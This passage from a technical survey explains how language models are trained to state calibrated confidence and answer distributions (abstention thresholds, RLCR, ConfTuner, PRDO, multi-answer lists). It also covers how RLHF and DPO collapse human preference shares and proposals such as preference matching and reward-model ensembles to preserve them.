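A model can also express doubt by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models guess because most tests give them no reason not to. Of ten popular benchmarks that it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. It proposes telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with success chance p earns on average

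p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy.

The instructions have to include the threshold, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given. If they do, one model can be the best at every threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls the ideal behaviour, answering above the threshold and abstaining below it, "behavioral calibration". Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

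Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 short factual questions. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, although always abstaining would have scored zero. The researchers also tried a simple remedy, having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the stated penalty was 1 point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable.

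A single threshold gives little information about confidence. If the threshold is 75%, the best response is the same whether p is 76% or 99%. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for abstaining, and nothing for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 31 points on HotpotQA, compared with 3 for RLCR. The comparison favours RLCR because the abstaining model was not trained to state a number.

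### Averaging over thresholds

Using many thresholds at once solves this problem. Suppose that stating confidence c commits the model to answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total rewards are

correct: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
wrong: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

Answering at threshold t is the bet from the second section with its stakes divided by 1 − t. The score is therefore proper for the same reason, and strictly proper if every threshold has a positive weight. Both rewards are zero at c = 0, so the score also meets Tan and colleagues' second condition, and a deliberately wrong answer never earns more than an honest attempt.

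If the weight is the same for every threshold, the rewards are c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid. If the weight is 2(1 − t), the rewards are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is RLCR. RLCR is thus equivalent to quizzing the model with a random penalty for errors, where low thresholds are more common than high ones.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is an average of this kind plus a fixed amount that depends on whether the answer is correct, and that this amount is at least as large for a correct answer as for a wrong one. The reward for correctness alone is the case with no weight on any threshold and one point for a correct answer.

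### ConfTuner and the choice of a confidence token

The derivations above treat c as a number that the model selects, but the model actually samples it from a distribution over the numbers it could write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train this distribution directly. The model first answers a question, and a program or another model checks the answer. If u(c) is the model's probability of writing c, the loss is

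Σ u(c) · (r − c)², summed over the allowed numbers, such as 0%, 1%, …, 100%.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, and the model states confidence c with probability u(c), the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σ u(c) · (p − c)². This is linear in u, like the expected reward for a single sampled answer, so the optimum puts all the probability on the allowed number closest to p. If p is two thirds, the best model writes 67% every time.

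Under ConfTuner's loss, a model that thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 80% does best by always writing 65%, so the spread of u is not a second-order distribution. If the loss instead graded the average of the possible numbers, a model that wrote 0% half the time and 100% the other half would score as well as one that always wrote 50%, and its users would see only complete doubt or complete certainty. ConfTuner's loss prevents this. When p is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 for the model that writes 0% or 100% and 0.25 for the model that always writes 50%.

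RLCR samples a number from u and applies the squared error to it, so its penalty on confidence has the same expected value as ConfTuner's loss. ConfTuner computes the sum exactly, which avoids sampling noise. The answer is already fixed when ConfTuner's training adjusts the confidence, so the loss gives the model no incentive to make deliberate errors, but also none to answer better.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. Training Llama-3.1-8B took only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four GPUs. Its calibration error fell from 48 points to 4 on HotpotQA and from 28 to 11 on average over five datasets, while its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2% to 33.2%. Although the loss is proper for all three models, calibration error on HotpotQA fell much less for Qwen2.5-7B (from 63 points to 42) than for Ministral-8B (from 68 to 10).

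### What the stated number measures

A stated confidence could reflect the model's own uncertainty, based on how it arrived at the answer, or it could be a learned guess about how often similar answers to similar questions are correct. The scores can't distinguish between the two. If a model gets 60% of one kind of question right, 60% is the best report however the model produces it. The difference matters on unfamiliar questions, where a guess based on the training questions may no longer apply.

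Several results suggest that a model's stated confidence is a learned guess. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier was given only the question and the first model's written response, yet it was almost as well calibrated as RLCR on HotpotQA and better at separating right from wrong answers in maths. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model whose internal workings Llama couldn't access. Llama's average calibration error was 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o's own confidence. This shows that a model trained to rate another model's answers can be better calibrated than an untrained model rating its own, but not how it would compare with a model trained to rate its own.

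Llama's confidence was also informative when it had to state the number before writing an answer. Its separation was then 0.64, compared with 0.67 when it answered first and 0.59 for the untrained model stating its confidence first. Much of the gain from training therefore required only the question, although the model may partly work out its answer before writing it. Calibration also depended on the training questions. A version of Llama trained on school maths had a calibration error of 23 points on HotpotQA, compared with 4 for the version trained on HotpotQA.

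Other results are hard to explain if the model's stated confidence is only a guess based on the question. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 complete responses to each question and compared them with 16 assessments of one fixed response. Stated confidence varied noticeably more across the complete responses, so it depended on the particular reasoning or answer. This doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its own uncertainty, because an outside reader would also judge different responses differently.

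The model's internal activity would provide more direct evidence, but the results conflict. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on Llama's final internal state, without changing the model. It reached a separation of 0.66, close to ConfTuner's 0.67, which suggests that much of the information was there before training. Damani and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the correctness-trained Qwen model, and it reached only 0.55 on HotpotQA. The classifier's calibration error was still only 10 points, because giving every answer a confidence near the average accuracy is enough for good calibration.

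If a model's stated confidences were consistent beliefs, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers would add up to at most 100%. For the RLCR model, they added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more on unfamiliar datasets. The evidence best suggests that the stated confidence is a learned judgement of the question and the written response together, perhaps with some help from internal signals. Good calibration on the training questions is therefore weak evidence that the stated confidence will be reliable elsewhere.

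## Training a model to state a distribution over answers

A single stated confidence describes only one answer. If a model gives appendicitis a probability of 40%, the other 60% could belong mostly to a kidney stone or be spread over twenty rare conditions. We can get the rest of the distribution either by having the model write several answers with a probability for each, or by using a program to read the probabilities it gives to the possible answers once it has finished reasoning.

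### Several answers in one response

Puri and colleagues train a model to reason once and then write a list of K different answers, with K = 3 in their main experiments. The basic reward is the number of correct answers in the list. When a question has only one right answer, the reward is 1 if the list contains it and 0 otherwise, so training maximises pass@K within a single response.

An extended version, multi-answer RLCR, also has the model state a confidence cᵢ in each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

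reward = Σ rᵢ − (1/K) Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward from the previous section. A list that repeats an answer earns nothing. When only one answer can be right, a list whose confidences add up to more than 1 also loses a separate reward for correct formatting.

Let pᵢ be the chance that answer i is correct. For any list, the best confidences are cᵢ = pᵢ, and the expected reward is then

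Σ [(1 − 1/K) pᵢ + pᵢ²/K].

Each term grows with pᵢ, so the reward elicits the K answers most likely to be correct and the probability of each. Suppose four answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and K = 3. An honest list of the top three earns 0.70 on average, and replacing the third answer with the fourth lowers this to 0.62. The limit on the sum never penalises an honest list, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 1.

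As with other rewards for single outputs, training favours one best output for each prompt. That output is a list of answers with probabilities, so it still expresses uncertainty.

The list still leaves out part of the distribution. In the example, it shows that other answers have a total probability of 0.1, but not how many there are or how likely each is. When several answers can be right at once, the list also doesn't show whether they tend to be right together. If two diagnoses each have a 50% chance, the chance that at least one is right could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the most likely one first.

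### Coverage and accuracy on three tasks

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model is given a patient's symptoms and history, and the answer is a set of plausible diagnoses. The HotpotQA questions each have one right answer, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs are missing. MBPP consists of short programming problems. To get three answers from models trained to give one, the researchers either collected three separate responses or prompted the model to list three answers. Each cell gives the average number of correct answers in a set of three, then the accuracy of a single answer, which is the first one if the model gave a list.

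| Training | Medical | Question answering | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, one answer | 0.62 / 50% | 0.17 / **19%** | 0.98 / 29% |
| The same model, prompted for three | 0.67 / 42% | 0.23 / 17% | 0.95 / 35% |
| Correctness, three answers | **0.79** / 42% | **0.27** / **19%** | 1.35 / **49%** |
| RLCR, one answer | 0.65 / **55%** | 0.22 / 17% | 0.89 / 27% |
| The same model, prompted for three | 0.49 / 32% | 0.23 / 17% | 0.92 / 35% |
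| RLCR, three answers | 0.77 / 43% | **0.27** / **19%** | **1.38** / 48% |

On the medical task, RLCR with three answers found more correct diagnoses than RLCR with one, but its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The single-answer model is better for someone who reads only the first diagnosis. The drop may come mainly from having to list three answers rather than from the new reward. When the model trained on correctness to give one answer had to list three, its accuracy fell from 50% to 42%, the same as the model trained to list three.

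The coding gains are the largest, but the single-answer models are a weak baseline. When prompted for three programs, the original model, without any training, solved 34% to 37% of the problems with its first one, more than the single-answer models did. The researchers also counted two programs as different whenever their syntax trees differed, so a higher count of correct programs doesn't always mean more ideas. In one of their examples, two of the three "different" programs both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths.

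Listing several answers in one response uses fewer tokens than sampling them separately. On the medical task, three diagnoses with confidences took 510 tokens in one response and 1,378 tokens across three responses.

### Calibration of the listed answers

This table gives the calibration error of the top answer, in percentage points.

| Training | Medical | Question answering | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
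| Correctness, one answer | 34 | 48 | 56 |
| RLCR, one answer | 2 | **13** | 53 |
| Correctness, three answers | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| RLCR, three answers | **1** | 31 | **37** |

Multi-answer RLCR worked very well on the medical task. On coding it had the lowest error, but that error was still large, at 37 points. On question answering it did much worse than single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to give confidences that add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer.

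The reward discourages this habit. Suppose the three most likely answers have probabilities of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05. Stating these probabilities earns an average reward of about 0.20, while scaling them up to add to 1 earns about 0.13. But if nearly every sampled list adds up to 1, training has few honest lists to reinforce. The researchers found that exploration during training didn't overcome the habit.

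A different format could make the habit harmless. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tells the model to list fewer than five answers, always include "None of the above", and make the probabilities sum to 1. An honest model can then put the leftover probability on "None of the above".

### Reading the probabilities after the reasoning

If the possible answers form a short list, the probability of each one is easy to compute once the model has written its reasoning. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO), where a rationale is the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

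The model writes four rationales for each question. After each one, a program reads the probability that the model gives each option, such as the letters A to J, of being the next token. Training applies the Brier score to this distribution and follows the score's exact gradient. The rationale itself receives no reward, and a penalty keeps the model's reasoning close to that of the original model. In use, the model writes one rationale. Its answer is the option with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

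PRDO scores each of the four distributions separately instead of scoring their average. The Brier score of the average equals the average of the four Brier scores plus a term that measures how much the distributions disagree. If answers A and B are equally likely, a model could become certain of A after half of its rationales and certain of B after the rest. The average would be honest, but a user who sees one response would see false certainty.

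Gao and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled the logical relation between each pair of sentences. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's distribution after one rationale and the distribution of human labels. The distance was about 0.07 when training scored each distribution separately and 0.33 when it scored the average.

### Replacing the Brier score with a linear score

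Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, PRDO uses a proper score and follows an exact gradient instead of relying on sampled answers. Either difference could explain its results. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues trained models with the same method but replaced the Brier score with 2q(y) − 1, a rescaled linear score that leaves out only the sum of squared probabilities.

The experiments used two small Qwen3 models and two tasks. One task was MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. In the other, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a school maths problem is correct. The main measure was how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on, so lower is better.

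| Model and task | Average error, Brier score | Average error, linear score | Difference in accuracy (Brier minus linear, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | **44.4%** | 54.8% | +1.2 |
| 1.7 billion, MMLU-Pro | **31.7%** | 43.6% | +0.1 |
| 0.6 billion, checking maths | **10.0%** | 23.5% | +2.1 |
| 1.7 billion, checking maths | 6.2% | **5.9%** | −0.6 |

The Brier score was clearly better in three of the four cases, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Before temperature scaling, the calibration error on MMLU-Pro was 11 to 12 points with the Brier score and 52 to 56 with the linear score. Because each question has one fixed answer, this difference must come from questions that the model had not learned to answer. This is good evidence that the proper score itself matters, not just the exact gradient.

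The exception is the larger model on maths checking, where the Brier version also became overconfident, giving at least 99% confidence to 92% of its wrong answers. Training with the log score worked better, with an average error of about 2.5%. This may be because the Brier score does little to correct a model that is already confidently wrong. When a model gives a correct yes-or-no answer a probability of only 1%, a small increase in that answer's logit raises the log score about 25 times as fast as the Brier score. The penalty on changes to the reasoning may also have contributed to the overconfidence, because the share of wrong answers with at least 99% confidence fell to 31% without it.

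### PRDO compared with other training methods

Gao and colleagues also compared PRDO with GRPO on MMLU-Pro, using four models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. PRDO was 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more accurate, and its confidence was much more useful for deciding which answers to accept. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained using PRDO, a system could accept the most confident 28% of answers before the error rate among them passed 20%. With GRPO, it could accept 0.5%. These figures use the confidence cut-off that was best in hindsight. The researchers also tried choosing cut-offs on separate questions, requiring strong evidence that the error rate would stay below 20%. They found a cut-off that met this requirement in 10 of 12 PRDO runs and in none of the GRPO runs.

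PRDO does not always improve accuracy. On maths checking, the smallest model was 2 points less accurate with PRDO than with GRPO over five runs, although its confidence still separated right from wrong answers better. PRDO does not reward the reasoning, which may limit it on tasks where the model needs better reasoning.

RLCR with a single stated confidence scored 16 to 19 points worse than PRDO on MMLU-Pro, using the same average error. The researchers planned this comparison after seeing the results of the RLCR runs. Training was short, and RLCR's stated confidence settled near the model's overall accuracy, so the model may have had too little time to learn to vary its confidence from question to question.

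### Which method suits which task

PRDO needs a fixed list of options, each identifiable from its first token, so it doesn't work for a diagnosis written in the model's own words. The program also needs access to the model's probabilities. But the distribution requires no extra tokens and covers every option. Most of the Qwen3 training runs took one to two hours on one GPU.

Multi-answer RLCR works through text alone and lets the model propose its own answers, but it needs a way to decide which answers are correct and which mean the same thing. Puri and colleagues used exact matching for diagnoses, and their models' answers for one patient included both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same condition. If a model splits its probability between two names, neither number is the probability of the condition.

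The methods also differ in whether the reported distribution matches the model's samples. With PRDO they match once the rationale is fixed, because the program reads the same probabilities from which the model would draw its answer. Temperature scaling changes the reported numbers, so the match is exact only if sampling uses the same temperature. If the model writes a new rationale for each sample, the samples follow the average of the distributions that the different rationales produce. On ChaosNLI these distributions were almost identical, so a single one nearly described all the samples. Multi-answer RLCR scores only what the model writes, so the reported distribution need not match the samples.

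### How well stated and sampled distributions agree

Models without either kind of training have shown large gaps between the distributions they state and their next-token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, gave three models questions from the World Values Survey and compared the percentages each model wrote for the options with its next-token probabilities for them. The two distributions had the same most likely answer on only 56% to 68% of the questions. The written distributions were also much flatter, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for the next-token probabilities and 0.77 for the people surveyed.

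Some of this gap may be reasonable, because a model asked to answer as a typical member of a group could sensibly give the group's most common answer every time. That could explain why the next-token distribution is narrower, but not why the model's most likely answer so often differs from the group's.

The written distribution is usually the more accurate description of people:

- In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests models on behavioural-science tasks, most general-purpose models came closer to human responses when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled from them. The rankings of models under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.51, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.
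- *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings and found that stated distributions predicted the spread of human labels significantly better.

These comparisons use human responses as the standard. *SelfReflect* (2025) instead tests whether a model can describe its own answer distribution, by measuring how well a written summary matches the answers the model gives when sampled. Models failed at this even with reasoning or fine-tuning. They succeeded when the researchers first sampled several answers and put them in the prompt, but this requires the repeated sampling that writing the distribution in one response would avoid.

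One remedy is to train the model so that its samples match a given distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) worked with a small model that could usually name the type and parameters of a distribution in its prompt but couldn't sample from it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Their reward for a sampled outcome is twice the difference between the outcome's target probability and its share of the other samples in the group. This is twice PSPO's reward, with the target probability in place of correctness.

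Training lowered the coin's probability of heads to 4%. On types of distribution not seen in training, the typical error fell from 0.59 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 means the model samples as well as a perfect sampler. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Ordinary training on the target probabilities fitted the training examples better but lowered the general knowledge score by 10 points.

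In most of these experiments the prompt supplied the target distribution, so they mainly show that a model can learn to follow it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the distribution from context, such as the balls in an urn or a respondent's country, and training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. The same reward could use the model's own stated distribution as its target, with a proper score to encourage the model to state it honestly, but Arabi and colleagues did not test this.

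## Preserving the distribution of human preferences

Many questions of taste and values have no correct answer, but a model can still learn the distribution of people's preferences among responses. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, A's preference share against B is 70%. Developers usually collect preferences by showing people two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. The usual training method can learn the preference shares accurately in its first step but lose them in its second.

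### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first step trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number r, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two rewards into a predicted share:

share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training applies the log score to this prediction each time someone chooses between two responses. Because the log score is strictly proper, the best prediction is the true share of people who prefer each response. If 70% of people prefer A, the best reward gap between A and B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. One vote per pair is enough if the model sees many similar pairs.

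*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that this loss is lowest when the predicted shares are as close as possible to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs people compared. The predictions are exactly right if the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the true shares.

This works only if the training data keep individual votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that many datasets replace several people's votes with one majority label. A model trained on those labels with the same log score learns to predict that everyone prefers A.

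### How the second step loses the shares

The second step trains the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward, usually with the KL penalty described earlier. The best policy is then proportional to q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where q₀ is the reference distribution and β the strength of the penalty. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so

q(A)/q(B) = q₀(A)/q₀(B) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

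Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and β = 0.1. A 70/30 split in favor of A then gives odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1, so the policy gives A 99.98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Share of people who prefer A | How often the policy gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
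|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Setting β = 1 preserves the preference shares only if the reference model is evenly split, which is rare. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of responses from a reference model based on Llama-2-7B and found that one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that length may be the reason, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. If the reference model makes B 10,000 times as likely as A, even training with β = 0.1 leaves A with only 32% of the probability, although 70% of people prefer it.

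### Direct preference optimization and proper losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. The formula for the optimum implies r(y) = β ln(q(y)/q₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for both responses. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy with the log loss on people's choices.

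The loss is strictly proper for the predicted share, but the model doesn't give A at that rate. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β = 0.1, a DPO model predicts a 70% share exactly when it gives A 4,784 times as often as B. A program with access to the model's probabilities could recover the learned share, but someone who only reads samples would almost never see B.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, show that DPO is one case of a much larger family built from Savage's theory of proper losses and a theory of human choice. A member of the family has three parts:

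- The penalty for leaving the reference model is the Bregman divergence of a proper loss. DPO uses the KL divergence, which comes from the log loss.
- An increasing curve F turns the difference between two responses' utilities into a share. The shares for A and B may add up to less than 1, which allows for people who decline to choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry curve, which doesn't allow for this.
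- A second proper loss grades the predicted share. DPO uses the log loss again.

Designers can choose the three parts independently. According to the main theorem, for any strictly increasing loss function of the utility gap and any strictly increasing curve, some strictly proper loss connects the two. This function of the gap need not be convex, although nearly all variants of DPO use a convex one. The framework also covers common additions to DPO, such as margins and length corrections.

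Despite this freedom, some combinations don't recover preference shares. A proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome has one part for each outcome, and the theorem fits only one of them to the chosen function. DPO-style training uses the same function whichever response wins, which is correct only if the two parts mirror each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the loss is exp(−gap) when A wins and exp(gap) when B wins. The expected loss is lowest at a gap of 0.42, which the Bradley–Terry curve converts to a share of 60%. Recovering the 70% share requires a steeper curve that matches this loss.

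Zhou and colleagues therefore show which losses the theory permits, but they don't show that a trained model's samples follow people's preferences. In a small experiment, they compared three versions of a new loss with the exponential loss, and the new versions won 45%, 55% and 53% of comparisons.

### Adding an entropy term to match preferences

Xiao and colleagues proposed a way to make the samples follow the shares, which they call preference matching. It replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term, so the policy maximises

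Σ q(y) r(y) − Σ q(y) ln q(y).

Let t(y) be exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. The objective then equals a constant minus the KL divergence of q from t, so the only optimum is q = t. If there are two responses and their rewards differ by ln(7/3), the optimum gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. An entropy bonus failed to preserve honest distributions when the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but it works here because a good reward model outputs the logarithm of each response's share.

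Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other term will do. Suppose the objective adds a term R(q(y)) to the reward of each response. At the optimum, moving a little probability between responses gains nothing, so r + R(q) + q · R′(q) must be the same for all of them. Matching requires r = ln q plus a constant. The slope of q · R(q) must therefore be −ln q plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(q) = −ln q + C₁ + C₂/q.

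The last two terms add only a constant to the objective, which leaves entropy with a weight of exactly 1.

The method failed when applied directly to language. With the small model OPT-1.3B, it produced unreadable text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is higher when a model's text is less predictable. Most strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards a model for spreading probability over them. A conditional version applies the entropy term only to text that is likely enough under the reference model, and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest.

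They measured success by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's predicted share. With β = 1, the average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The match was still poor, since a policy that was certain of one response whenever the reward model predicted an even split would score 0.69. The Llama model's responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. The test measures agreement with the reward model, so it would not detect errors in the reward model's shares.

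Matching over complete texts is also a problem because the same opinion can be worded in several ways. If people like two wordings of opinion A equally, and 70% prefer either one to opinion B, the matching policy gives each wording 7/3 times the probability of B. A then gets 82% in total, rather than the 70% it would get with one wording.

Slocum and colleagues later split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The optimal policy is proportional to q₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward term preserves the 70/30 ratio, and a reference model that favours B by 99 to 1 shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

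Slocum and colleagues call the case α = 1 a proper scoring rule. Its optimum matches the preference shares when the reference policy is uniform, but the objective measures the policy against a reward model's estimate of those shares rather than people's actual choices.

In their experiments, raising α made responses more varied with less damage than raising the sampling temperature. On the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts, their method beat DPO by 10%, while DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Full matching at α = 1 lowered quality, which they suggest was partly due to noise, and a value between 0.1 and 1 worked best. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, and if much of that was random error, favouring the majority would help remove it.

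### What comparisons cannot reveal

Whether to preserve disagreement or average it away depends on its cause, which a preference share doesn't show. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three populations that all split evenly between A and B when each person must choose once:

| Cause of the even split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Says "no preference", if allowed |
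|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so people guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They suggest averaging out the noise in the first case, personalising responses in the second, and asking for more information or abstaining in the third. No analysis of single forced choices can tell the cases apart. Asking the same person twice measures how much of the disagreement is stable, and allowing "no preference" shows who was guessing. As with the repeated labels discussed earlier, the first answer must not influence the second, because someone who remembers and repeats their first answer would make the disagreement look more stable than it is.

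Pairwise comparisons don't fully determine the distribution of preferences in a population, even when each person's preferences are firm. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of a third of people in the second. Preference matching would give B a third of the time in both. Asking people to pick the best of three would distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

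The Bradley–Terry formula adds errors of its own, because it requires odds to multiply. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds of A against C must be (7/3)², which means that 84% prefer A to C. The real share could be quite different.

The largest errors come from cycles. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If people compare every pair equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the log loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a single reward per response can't represent a cycle.

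The choice of pairs can make the error worse. If people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the formula fits both shares perfectly. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although only 33% do. More votes on the same two pairs wouldn't correct this.

### Matching shares with several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward function with a small weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. They measure the error as the squared difference between this weight and this share, averaged over pairs. Three equally weighted functions with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB exactly reproduce the cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer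 C to A.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt and known shares, but a small ensemble can be approximately calibrated. If we draw k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair with share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points, regardless of the population's size.

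The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but nobody observes people's complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first reward model to fit the fraction of votes for each response, train each later model on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. The vote fractions are noisy because few people judge each pair, but the noise adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's error, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best.

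They trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on the open model Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM (votes from models, not people) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function that picks one winner for each pair. Using more than about six brought little further improvement. When the models in an ensemble ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed substantially, and they agreed most on Reddit TL;DR.

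The baseline in this comparison is weak. It always picks the majority's choice, so when the true share is 70% it effectively predicts 100%, for a squared error of 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70%, but the comparison doesn't include one, so the results don't show that an ensemble predicts shares better than a normal reward model. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has a consistent point of view and could be used to train its own policy, although the researchers ranked existing responses instead of training those policies.

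An ensemble could also contain an extreme reward function. Halpern and colleagues prove that a designer can remove members that disagree with people far more than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak when people are divided, because a function is an outlier under the theorem only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best function does. On MultiPref, any reward function must disagree with a random person at least 37% of the time, so an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time.

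Even perfect pairwise calibration doesn't determine how the policies behave. Suppose half the population ranks three options ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, so that every pairwise preference is split 50-50. An ensemble with one function for each of these two rankings never produces B, while an equally weighted ensemble of all six possible rankings produces B a third of the time. Both ensembles match the population's pairwise preferences exactly.

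### Should a model reproduce the shares?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do once it has learned what share of people hold each preference. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works on representing diverse preferences and found three aims. A model can cover the range of views that people hold, follow a perspective that the user specifies, or give each response as often as a population would. Only the last aim requires the model's samples to match the shares.

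The case for matching is strongest when one model answers the same question for millions of people. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with support of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% for four policies. If the model gives the most popular answer 99% of the time, its readers will rarely see the views of the other 45%. Matching also suits simulated surveys, where each output stands for one respondent. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models to match measured distributions of human values, and notes that few papers attempt this.

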